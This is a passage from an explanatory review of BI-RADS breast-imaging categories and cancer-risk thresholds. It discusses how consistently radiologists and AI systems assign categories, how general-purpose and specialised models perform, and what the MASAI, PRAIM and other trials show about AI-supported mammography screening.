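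The list of findings that qualify for category 3 also makes sense under decision theory. The benefit of an immediate biopsy depends on how much a patient with cancer would lose by waiting. For a smooth-edged mass, the loss is small because growth would probably be visible at the next visit. The loss could be much greater for an architectural distortion, which can be cancer even if it looks unchanged. The two findings can therefore deserve different biopsy thresholds, and a 1.5% risk might justify delaying biopsy of the mass but not of the distortion. The BI-RADS rules reflect this difference only roughly, but a single 2% cut-off for every finding ignores it.

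Those who prefer probabilities are right that categories discard information that could help a patient, that a full decision analysis would not need categories, and that a label such as "probably benign" can hide a risk above the threshold. After a complete work-up, a calibrated probability for a single finding would give a doctor more information than a 4A or 4B label.

As defenders of the categories rightly argue, a number is useful only if it concerns the right finding at the right stage of care. Category 0 means the work-up is unfinished, category 3 means it is finished and waiting is reasonable, and category 6 means the diagnosis is already known. If a report gave only "1.5%" instead, the next doctor would have to find out which of these was true before doing anything.

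## How consistently do radiologists and AI systems assign BI-RADS categories?

An AI system could return a BI-RADS category, which comes with a recommended action, instead of a probability. This would help only if a category meant much the same thing regardless of who assigned it. In the United States overall, findings in each subcategory of category 4 prove to be cancer at roughly the expected rate. But the rates differ between hospitals and between patient groups, and radiologists who read the same mammogram often choose different categories.

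### Cancer rates in categories 4 and 5

The largest set of outcomes comes from the National Mammography Database, which collects results from several hundred US facilities. Elezaby, Li and colleagues (2018) used it to examine 125,447 category 4 diagnostic mammograms in *ACR BI-RADS Assessment Category 4 Subdivisions in Diagnostic Mammography*. Smaller studies give rates for comparison. In *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography* (2006), five radiologists re-read the mammograms and ultrasound images of 94 biopsied findings. *Prediction for Breast Cancer in BI-RADS Category 4 Lesion* covers patients at a Thai hospital, some of whom had only ultrasound. *MRI for the assessment of malignancy in BI-RADS 4 mammographic microcalcifications* covers only calcifications.

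| Category | BI-RADS range | US database | Five radiologists | Thai hospital | Calcifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | Above 2% to 10% | 7.6% | 6% | 4.1% | 18.3% |
| 4B | Above 10% to 50% | 22% | 15% | 29.8% | 41.7% |
| 4C | Above 50% to under 95% | 69.3% | 53% | 76.7% | 95.2% |
| 5 | At least 95% | Not studied | 91% | Not studied | Not studied |

The rates in the US database are all within the official ranges, but radiologists had subdivided only a third of their category 4 assessments. In the other two thirds, the category covered any risk from 2% to 95%.

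The calcification study is the clearest exception. Of 126 findings in category 4A, 23 (18.3%) were cancer, and the 95% confidence interval (11.9% to 26.1%) is entirely above the 10% ceiling. These patients also had MRI, so they may have been at higher risk than usual, but the rate is almost the same as the 18.4% in the hospital study of category 4A described earlier. The 91% for category 5 is below the official minimum, but it comes from only 78 ratings, many of which were of the same findings, so the gap could be due to chance.

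Even when the overall cancer rate for a category is right, it may not apply to a particular patient. At the Thai hospital, 19 of 37 patients over 60 with a 4B finding had cancer (51%), compared with 27% of those aged 36 to 60 and 1 of 15 younger patients (7%). An AI system that returned "4B" for both a 70-year-old woman and a 30-year-old woman would give the same label to very different risks.

### What happened to patients in category 3

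The 1.86% figure quoted earlier for category 3 comes from *Cancer Yield and Patterns of Follow-up for BI-RADS Category 3* (Berg, Berg and colleagues, 2020). Berg and colleagues used the same US database to study 45,202 women with no personal history of breast cancer. Radiologists had recalled these women from screening and assigned category 3 after further imaging.

Of these women, 1,574 had an immediate biopsy, and 72 of them (4.6%) had cancer. That rate is more than twice the 2% limit, so doctors or patients may have chosen biopsy for some of the more worrying findings. The other 43,628 women agreed to wait, and 810 of them (1.86%) were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Including the immediate biopsies raises the rate to 1.95%, which is too close to 2% to tell whether the true rate is above or below the limit.

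More than half of the 810 cancers (468) were found at or before the six-month visit. Of the women who attended that visit, 1.5% had cancer, as did 1.2% of those still under surveillance who attended at twelve months. These results are a good argument against some experts' proposal to move the first visit from six months to a year.

*Six-month Follow-up Appropriate for BI-RADS 3 Findings on Mammography* (2020), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, adds that about a third of the cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ. Of the staged invasive cancers diagnosed within six months, 12% had spread to the lymph nodes. Sickles's early series looked more reassuring because all 17 cancers were stage 0 or 1. But the cancers in the 12% may already have spread by the first mammogram, so that figure does not show that waiting did harm.

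Elezaby, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Utilization and Cancer Yield of Probably Benign Assessment Category*, studied category 3 in all diagnostic mammography, including examinations done for reasons other than a recall. Radiologists used it in 15.5% of about three million examinations. Of the 220,672 women in this category who had a biopsy or at least two years of imaging follow-up, 0.91% had cancer. This was about half the rate in the 2020 study, probably because the wider group included many women with less worrying findings.

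Again, the risk varied widely around the average. The odds of cancer were 4.27 times as high for calcifications and 3.77 times as high for women over 70. If a woman with neither had a 0.6% risk, a similar woman with calcifications would have a risk of about 2.5%, and a similar woman over 70 about 2.2%, both above the limit for category 3. The odds were also 1.23 times as high when the radiologist had earlier mammograms for comparison, which fits the rule that category 3 is mainly for first examinations.

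A personal history of breast cancer makes a bigger difference. AuntMinnie's *BI-RADS 3 means biopsy with prior breast cancer history* reports on nearly 68,000 women with category 3 findings. About 2,100 of them (3.1%) had already had breast cancer, and doctors found 339 cancers in this group, a rate of about 16%. Software that analyzes only the mammogram could assign category 3 to such a woman without accounting for her history, which is the clearest reason against waiting.

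All these rates leave out women whose outcomes nobody recorded. According to RSNA, the 2020 study excluded 108,811 women for insufficient follow-up. The examination was too recent for 64,417 of them, which leaves 44,394, about as many as the study included. If slightly more than 2.1% of those women had cancer, the combined rate for women who waited would be above 2%. Their rate could equally have been lower, because a woman with a new lump is more likely to come back. But she might go to a different hospital, and then the database would miss her cancer.

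AuntMinnie's *6-month follow-up effective for BI-RADS 3 mammo findings* reports that only 6% of the women in the study attended all three recommended follow-ups, at 6, 12 and 24 months. This is less concerning because radiologists moved 81% of the women to category 1 or 2 within two years, often before the last visit was due.

### How often do radiologists agree?

Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance:

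kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two radiologists read the same 1,000 mammograms and each recalls 100 people, but only 50 people are on both lists. The radiologists agree on those 50 and on the 850 whom neither recalled, so they agree in 90% of cases. If each had chosen 100 people at random, they would still have agreed in about 82% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Two radiologists can therefore have "moderate" agreement even when each recalls only half of the people the other recalls.

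Kappa for the final category was only 0.28 among the five radiologists in the 2006 study. They agreed better on the margin of a mass (0.48) than on the type of calcification (0.32), even though the type largely determines whether calcifications need a biopsy. The published counts show that they also disagreed on whether to recommend a biopsy. If each radiologist rated all 94 findings, 89 of the 470 ratings fell outside categories 4 and 5, although every finding had been biopsied, and eight of those 89 ratings were of cancers.

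*Inter-reader agreement of the BI-RADS CEM lexicon* (Zarcaro, Santonocito and colleagues, 2024) compared three radiologists on 462 findings. On images equivalent to standard mammograms, their agreement on the BI-RADS category had a kappa of 0.42. Their sensitivity was similar (74% to 78%) and their specificity somewhat similar (67% to 75%), so their overall accuracy showed little of how often they differed about individual patients.

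In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, 12 readers working without AI assigned BI-RADS categories 1 to 5 to both breasts of 314 people, and the researchers compared these with an expert's categories. The table groups the readers' categories by the action that usually follows.

| Expert's category | Readers chose 1 or 2 (routine screening) | Readers chose 3 (follow-up) | Readers chose 4 or 5 (biopsy) |
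|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| 3 | 63% | 26% | 11% |
| 4 | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| 5 | 14% | 6% | 80% |

Readers mostly agreed with the expert about breasts that looked clearly normal or clearly cancerous. They agreed much less about the cases in between, where a second opinion from software would be most useful. When the expert chose category 3, readers chose the same action only about a quarter of the time. The expert could have been wrong in some of these cases, and the readers could not choose category 0, which many radiologists would have used for an unclear finding at screening. The table therefore probably overstates how often patients would receive the wrong care, but radiologists clearly can assign different categories to the same image.

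Recall rates also vary between radiologists. In *Performance of Double Reading Mammography in an Iranian Population*, two radiologists read the same 642 breasts. One put 200 of them in category 0 and the other put 255. Ding and colleagues cite a US study in which only 59% of radiologists had a recall rate in the recommended range.

### Training on categories or on pathology

A developer who wants software to output a BI-RADS category can train it on mammograms that radiologists have already categorised. These are plentiful because every mammography report in the United States must include an assessment. Training adjusts the software to match the radiologists' categories as closely as possible, even when a finding they placed in category 4 was benign or one they placed in category 2 was cancer.

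Using labels from many radiologists partly cancels out one-off mistakes, but not shared habits. If the radiologists at a hospital regularly put calcifications with an 18% cancer risk in category 4A, a model trained on their reports would learn to do the same. Disagreement causes a different problem. For breasts that the expert put in category 3, the readers most often chose category 1. If a model had only the readers' labels for such images and returned the most common one, it would send those people back to routine screening.

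Category 0 is particularly hard to learn because it covers several situations. One of them, the need to compare with earlier mammograms, may have nothing to do with the image, so a program given only the image cannot learn it. Gulluk and Gevaert (2026) similarly note in *MAM-CLIP* that doctors assign category 0 for various reasons that can be strongly associated with other categories.

Gulluk and Gevaert tried to give their model some of the reasoning behind the labels by first training it on 2,313 captioned mammogram images from two teaching atlases, one of them the ACR's. They then trained it further on categorised images and tested it on three groups: categories 1 and 2, category 0, and categories 4 and 5. They scored it by average F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The captions improved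 the average score by 14% with 1,000 labelled images but made almost no difference with about 40,000, when the score on a Turkish dataset was about 0.70 either way.

The model has more basic limits as a guide to care. Gulluk and Gevaert left out category 3 because only one of their two datasets included it, so the model cannot recommend short-interval follow-up. They also describe categories 4 and 5 together as "malignant", although the 2018 database study found cancer in only 21% of category 4 biopsies. A perfect score on this test would show that the model could imitate the radiologists, but not that it could tell which suspicious findings were cancer.

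An older classifier from New York University picks the most likely screening category. Ding and colleagues tested it on the Emory and Vietnamese datasets described earlier and found that it almost never chose category 0. Its sensitivity for recall rounded to 0% in both datasets. A likely reason is that most people at screening are in category 1 or 2, so one of these is nearly always the most likely category, even for a person whose risk is much higher than average.

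Using pathology results avoids copying the radiologist's opinion, but most people who are screened never have a biopsy. In the hypothetical screening population, 180 of 10,000 people did. For everyone else, developers have to treat a period without a cancer diagnosis as evidence that there was no cancer. They can't do this for people who did not return, and they may label a breast with a slow-growing cancer as normal.

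Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mammography-based artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection, diagnosis, and BI-RADS categorization*, trained and tested a model on 24,866 breasts. They required a pathology result for every abnormality and more than two years of normal imaging for every breast without one. The benign abnormalities were therefore ones that someone had thought worth a biopsy or an operation, and 29% of all the breasts had cancer. In category 4B, 990 of 1,439 breasts (69%) were malignant, well above the official upper limit of 50%. This high rate is due more to how patients entered the study than to how radiologists assigned the category.

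Tan and colleagues compared the model with categories on which two senior radiologists agreed. In two test sets from a different clinic, the model had higher specificity (91% and 92%, against 65% and 74%) but lower sensitivity (77% and 85%, against 86% and 90%). They counted a score above 0.5 as malignant, which is a very high cut-off for a decision with a 2% threshold. Across these test sets and a validation set from the clinic that supplied the training data, this cut-off would have avoided biopsies of 427 benign breasts in categories 4B and 4C but missed 190 cancers in those categories. That is just over two benign biopsies avoided for each missed cancer, whereas the 2% threshold implies that missing one cancer is justified only if it avoids at least 49 benign biopsies. A lower cut-off might give a much better result from the same scores.

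Outcome labels could not make up for missing images either. The radiologists had assigned category 0 to 407 breasts, 43 of which had cancer. When they re-read the mammograms with the model's help, they identified only 7 of the 43 as malignant. Most of these patients needed the extra views or ultrasound that category 0 calls for.

### General-purpose AI models

The benchmark by Abbasian Ardakani and colleagues tested models available in early 2026 that were not built for mammography. The best of them estimated the probability of cancer about as well as radiologists but were worse at assigning BI-RADS categories and making biopsy decisions. The researchers ran every test twice, once with plain images and once with a hand-drawn outline of the lesion, called a mask.

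On standard mammograms, the models chose the right category for 35% to 41% of breasts without the outline and 31% to 45% with it. When their probabilities were converted into a benign or malignant answer, accuracy was 65–72% without the outline and 73–79% with it, close to the radiologists' 64–83%. The outline therefore helped the models judge whether a lesion was malignant, but someone had to find the lesion before it could be outlined.

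It had an odd effect on biopsy decisions. Two breast radiologists had put 131 of the 215 breasts in category 4 or 5. The table shows how many of those 131 each model sent to biopsy (sensitivity) and how many of the other 84 it did not send (specificity).

| Model | Sensitivity and specificity, plain images | Sensitivity and specificity, lesion outlined |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 69% and 63% | 91% and 39% |
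| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 72% and 65% | 100% and 1% |
| Sonnet-4.6 | 87% and 29% | 99% and 25% |
| Muse Spark | 85% and 50% | 95% and 45% |

When the lesion was outlined, Gemini recommended biopsy for all but one of the 215 breasts. Its accuracy was 61%, the same as if it had recommended biopsy for every breast. The models seem to have treated the outline as a sign that the lesion was suspicious, although the researchers had outlined benign lesions too.

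With the outline, Sonnet had the highest AUC of any model for separating cancers from benign lesions (0.87), but it recommended biopsy for three quarters of the breasts that the radiologists would not have biopsied. Its probabilities contained useful information that its biopsy decisions did not reflect. A clinic might do better to check such a model's probabilities against outcomes and apply its own threshold than to accept the model's recommendations.

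The models did better with contrast-enhanced mammography, in which an injected dye shows areas with a rich blood supply. The best model, Muse Spark with the outline, chose the right category for 56% of breasts, compared with 62% to 83% for the three radiologists. Its biopsy decisions were 83% accurate, which was not significantly different from the accuracy of one of the radiologists.

These figures may not carry over to a clinic. The images came from a single centre and were compressed as JPEGs, which can blur fine calcifications. The dataset is public, so the models may have been trained on it, and each model read each case only once. Results for general-purpose models also vary widely between studies. Abbasian Ardakani and colleagues list published accuracies from 9.6% to 66.2% for an older model, ChatGPT-4o, in assigning BI-RADS categories.

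### MammoSeek: a category with a separate recall decision

MammoSeek, the experimental system from Ding and colleagues, uses both kinds of output. A language model that can read images works as an agent, selecting which software tools to use and when. The model assigns a category, but a separate formula determines whether to recall the patient. The process has five steps.

1. The agent looks at the four standard views and writes a first impression of each breast.
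2. It can then call on two image models. One scores each breast for malignancy, and the other lists candidate findings with their position, size and score. Most of the candidates are false alarms.
3. The agent chooses which candidates to enlarge. For each one it gets a close-up, a wider view and a version that preserves detail in the brightest areas, where calcifications would otherwise merge into a white blob. It also gets an estimate of whether the finding is malignant and whether it is a mass or calcifications. Another tool helps it look for the same finding on the other view.
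4. Following written BI-RADS instructions, the agent assigns category 0, 1 or 2 and describes what it found. The instructions reserve categories 3 to 5 for diagnostic work-ups.
5. A logistic regression combines the agent's category with three scores from the image models. If the result is above a cut-off, the system recalls the patient.

Ding and colleagues fitted the regression to pathology outcomes and set the cut-off at 90% specificity on their development data. The regression therefore treats the category as one piece of evidence about cancer and weights it according to past outcomes.

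| Result for individual breasts | Emory | VinDr-Mammo |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of recall | 50% | 51% |
| Specificity of recall | 90% | 89% |
| Agreement with radiologists' categories (weighted kappa) | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Positive breasts recalled with the main finding in the right place | 35% | 43% |
| Report accuracy (F1) | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The system missed half the breasts with cancer at Emory, far too many for it to read mammograms alone. Its reports were also weak, even though the test was fairly lenient. A description counted as correct if it gave the right type of finding and, for calcifications, the right broad group of shapes. It did not have to give the correct margin for a mass, although radiologists rely on the margin to choose a category.

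The agent's reports scored highest when it chose what to enlarge. On the Vietnamese data, the report score was 0.11 with no enlargement, 0.30 when the researchers forced the agent to enlarge candidates, and 0.38 when it chose for itself. At Emory, forced and chosen enlargement scored almost the same (0.23 and 0.24), so the main benefit there came from seeing enlarged images at all.

The agent's category barely changed how well the system ranked examinations. At Emory, the AUC was 0.82 with the agent and 0.81 without it, while on the Vietnamese data it was slightly higher without the agent. The category had a larger effect on sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off. On the Vietnamese data, adding it raised sensitivity from 28% to 51% and lowered specificity from 97% to 89%. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gain may reflect only closer agreement with radiologists, because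 that dataset has no pathology results. At Emory, where pathology defined the positive cases, the sum of sensitivity and specificity improved by just 2.4 percentage points.

The two decisions can also conflict because they are made separately. The formula may recall a breast in which the agent reported no finding, and the system then puts the highest-scoring candidate in the report. A radiologist would need to know when this happens, because the agent may have looked at that candidate and dismissed it.

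## When can a score alone decide how a screening mammogram is read?

A screening programme can act on an AI score without turning it into a probability or a BI-RADS category, as long as someone has fixed the cut-off and the resulting action in advance. The action usually concerns how the mammogram is read, such as how many radiologists look at it. For that purpose, the score only has to rank examinations well. Two European studies with more than half a million participants in total have used scores this way, and they are the best evidence that a score alone can be actionable.

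In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Most of these second readings confirm a normal result, because fewer than 1% of the people screened have cancer. A score that ranks exams well can help identify which ones are worth a second reading.

### The MASAI trial

In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the protocol. In the AI group, the AI system Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

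The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images unaided and then saw marks on the suspicious areas. Under the protocol, they were also to recall everyone in the top 1% of scores, except obvious false positives.

The table combines results from two papers on the trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the two-year results.

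| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
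| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives.

MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a person's last screening. The trial had a non-inferiority design, so it tested whether AI-supported reading was worse than standard reading by more than an agreed margin. That margin was 20% more interval cancers, which here meant a rate of about 2.11 per 1,000. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because the upper end is below 1.20, AI-supported reading met the non-inferiority criterion.

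The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so passing the test does not mean that AI reduced them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer, but the difference was between 82 and 93 cancers and could easily be due to chance.

The extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more with AI, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred over the next two years. Most of the others would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Detecting these harmless cancers would also raise the measured sensitivity. Somewhat reassuringly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and the increase in ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) included no extra low-grade cases.

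### What decided recall in MASAI?

The score determined the number of readers, but radiologists still decided whom to recall. They often disagreed with the software, even about examinations with its highest scores. In the safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, the software placed 490 examinations in the top 1%. Radiologists were instructed to recall nearly all of these women but recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Automatically recalling the other 301 would have raised the number of recalls in the AI group by 35%, from 861 to 1,162.

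MASAI tested triage, visible scores and marks together, so it cannot show which of them produced the extra detection. Triage alone would probably have reduced detection. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. The gain therefore probably came from the marks, or from radiologists paying closer attention to examinations with high scores. A clinic that used the triage rule but switched off the marks might not get the same results.

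A single centre read all the trial's mammograms, which came from one type of machine, and 15 of its 16 radiologists had more than two years of experience in breast imaging. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez warns that results may differ with other equipment or less experienced readers. Many Swedish regions have nonetheless started to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

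### PRAIM: a normal label and an alert

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which analysed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Software from the company Vara used two cut-offs. It labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious examinations, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had judged them unsuspicious. This alert, called the "safety net", marked the worrying area and prompted a second look. Examinations between the two cut-offs received neither the label nor the alert.

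Radiologists using the software saw the alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their assessment in 1,077. These second looks led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. The normal label was less reliable as a final answer, because radiologists found cancers in 20 women whose examinations carried it.

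After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. The recall rate was about the same (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000).

The adjustment matters a great deal because the groups were not randomized. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination after they could already see the normal label. Some read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis and instead weighted the examinations so that the groups had a similar mix of radiologists and a similar share of examinations with the normal label.

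Before this weighting, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the weighting. The researchers checked the method with a placebo analysis, in which the AI should have had no effect. The estimated difference in detection was close to zero, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so bias could still explain much of the 17.6% increase in detection.

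DCIS accounted for more than half of that increase, rising from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The study has not yet reported interval cancers, which would help show how much of the increase was useful early detection. MASAI is stronger evidence that the approach works, while PRAIM adds evidence from more sites, more radiologists and five makes of machine.

### Replacing one of two readers

AI can also replace one of two radiologists. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, described by AuntMinnie, researchers compared one radiologist plus Lunit's software with two radiologists, using mammograms from 55,581 women. The radiologist with the software found 4% more cancers with 4% fewer recalls, according to the summary by Eisemann and colleagues.

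*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) simulated the same change in Britain, using Google's software on 115,973 past examinations. British services send disagreements between readers, and in some places all proposed recalls, to arbitration by further readers. In the simulation, replacing the second reader cut ordinary readings by 46% but increased arbitration readings by 60%, and total reading time fell by 32%.

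The human and AI pair flagged 231 cancers that the two original readers had missed, and missed 40 that the readers had flagged. But the simulation replaced the reader before arbitration, and arbitrators might have rejected some of the extra cancers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes a country with 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, which makes the possible saving attractive.

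The EDITH trial, a much larger British test, started in November 2026 and should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram, and the National Health Service will change its practice only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as the current method, the Xinhua news agency reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026).

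### Leaving normal examinations unread

*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, by Allegretto, reports on a trial in Córdoba, Spain, whose results were published in March 2026. If Transpara rated an examination low risk, the researchers counted it as normal without a radiologist reading it. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Among 31,301 women, this reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, and the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%.

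For each additional cancer, the programme would thus have recalled about six more women without cancer. Detection and recall rose with two-dimensional mammography but stayed stable with tomosynthesis. Local rules may have contributed to the extra recalls. At the time of an earlier study, *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, women in Córdoba were recalled if either reader assigned a BI-RADS category of 3, 4 or 5, with no consensus meeting to reject doubtful cases.

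Every examination in the trial went through standard double reading as well as being read by the software, as ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* explains. This made the comparison fair, because both methods assessed the same women, and it gave radiologists a chance to find cancers that the software had dismissed. The trial therefore did not test what happens when those cancers go undetected.

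Other estimates of the loss come from past examinations. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. MASAI's figures imply a similar trade-off. In its safety analysis, about three quarters of the examinations in the AI group scored 1 to 7, and these contained only six (2.5%) of the group's 244 cancers.

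Neither estimate includes cancers that the radiologists also missed, but leaving an examination unread would not change the outcome for those. A practical problem is that screening staff sometimes learn things the images don't show. In MASAI, 114 of the 440 recalls among women who scored 1 to 9 were for symptoms they had reported, such as a lump. A programme that left low-scoring examinations unread would need another way to act on this information.

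### A cut-off for reading is not a cut-off for recall

The same score can perform badly when it triggers a different action, as a study by Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles shows. They ran Transpara on 26,693 past two-dimensional examinations and compared its labels with the radiologists' decisions. They published the results in September 2025, and *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports them.

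| Rule for recall | Share of women recalled |
|---|---|
| Radiologists' decisions | 7.2% |
| AI label "elevated" | 14% |
| AI label "intermediate" or "elevated" | 41.8% |

The software put 58.2% of the examinations in the low-risk group. Chen and colleagues suggest that radiologists could read these more quickly and spend the time saved on harder cases. But recalling everyone else would have meant almost six times as many recalls as the radiologists made. The "elevated" group included 3,625 false positives, and the "intermediate" group included another 7,365.

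The study came from a single centre, and the AI result did not affect any woman's care. The recall figures still show why someone has to choose the action along with the cut-off, since an "intermediate" label might justify a careful reading but would be a poor reason to recall a healthy woman.

The study also reports that 99.8% to 99.9% of the women below each AI cut-off did not have cancer. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that called everyone negative would be right 99.4% of the time in the invented screening population, where 60 of 10,000 people have cancer. If 86% of those 10,000 people were below the "elevated" cut-off and 0.2% of that group had cancer, the software would miss about 17 cancers.

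Most very high scores are false alarms, as with Transpara's top level. A Norwegian study, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, included 129,385 screening examinations and 947 screen-detected or interval cancers. Even if all of those cancers had scored in the top 5%, about 85% of the examinations in that group would have been false alarms.

A programme could offer people with high scores a more sensitive test instead of an ordinary recall. The review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish simulation in which a high score after a normal double reading led to further assessment, for example by MRI. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in a randomised trial, reported in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

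### How programmes choose the cut-off

Workload largely explains the MASAI cut-off. About a tenth of examinations score 10 by design. If those get two readings and the others get one, radiologists do 1.1 readings per person screened instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The actual reduction was 44%, including consensus meetings. The PRAIM developers likewise used past German examinations to find cut-offs that would label about 60% as normal and trigger the alert for 1.5%.

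The number of cancers at each level shows whether such a division is sensible. The table uses data from the AI group in MASAI's safety analysis. Its last column uses Lång and colleagues' assumption that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour.

| Score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 | Time for one radiologist to read enough examinations to find one cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
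| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | About 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 | About 17 minutes |

A programme with a severe shortage of radiologists might stop reading the mammograms in the lowest-scoring group, while one with more staff might give those scored 8 or 9 a second reading. Both choices could be reasonable, even with the same software.

Recall capacity can set the cut-off when AI acts as a reader. Kelly and colleagues chose cut-offs from past data to meet target recall rates, then ran the software silently at two London screening services. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the cut-offs, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The software still ranked examinations as well as before, but its scores had shifted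 since the original data were collected in 2016. The old cut-offs would have sent a very large number of disagreements to arbitration.

The third consideration is how many missed cancers a programme will tolerate. The MASAI researchers set their 20% margin by weighing interval cancers against reading workload. Someone who valued radiologists' time less could reasonably have asked for a smaller margin, which would have required a larger trial. The same results would have failed with a 10% margin, because the upper end of the confidence interval was 18%.

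None of these choices depends on the 2% biopsy limit, which applies to a finding after a complete work-up. A doctor also can't use the average cancer rate among women with a given score to decide whether to biopsy a particular mass. In MASAI, 7.2% of the 2,875 women who scored 10 had a cancer found at screening, well above 2%, but radiologists recalled only 416 of them, and those women had more imaging before anyone decided on a biopsy. Women who scored 8 or 9 had an average cancer detection rate of 0.47%, well below 2%, but 30 of them had cancer and needed a biopsy.

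### What a wrong score costs

The harm from an error depends on what the score triggers and on whether a radiologist can still correct it.

| Action based on the score | If the score is too high | If the score is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Add an alert or a reader | Radiologists spend more time, and may recall a healthy person | The person gets the usual reading |
| Remove the second reader | The person gets an unnecessary second reading | One radiologist has to find the cancer alone |
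| Leave the examination unread | A radiologist reads a normal mammogram | The cancer stays hidden until symptoms or a later screening |
| Recall automatically | A healthy person has a work-up | The person depends on the radiologists' reading, if there is one |

A score is easiest to justify as an additional reader, because examinations with low scores still receive usual care. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, examinations with scores above a preset cut-off went to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had judged them normal. PRAIM's alert worked similarly, and the resulting 541 recalls included 337 women without cancer, or fewer than two for each cancer found. The justification assumes that radiologists search just as carefully when they expect the software to catch their mistakes.

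Removing a reader takes away a safeguard, so it needs the kind of evidence about interval cancers that MASAI provides. Leaving examinations unread needs even stronger evidence, because no radiologist remains to catch the AI's errors.

PRAIM's figures allow a rough estimate of that last trade-off. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had labelled normal. Of these women, 82 had a biopsy and 20 had cancer. If all 20 were among those biopsied, leaving the examinations unread would have avoided 1,885 false recalls and 62 benign biopsies, but missed 20 cancers.

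At the 2% biopsy threshold, finding one cancer is worth the harm of 49 benign biopsies, so finding 20 is worth 980. By that judgement, the harms avoided would equal the benefit lost only if each false recall did about half as much harm as a benign biopsy (1,885 × 0.49 + 62 ≈ 980). That seems too high for recalls that mostly involved only more imaging. The benefit lost may also be larger, because these women might have waited longer than the six months or a year on which the 2% threshold is based.

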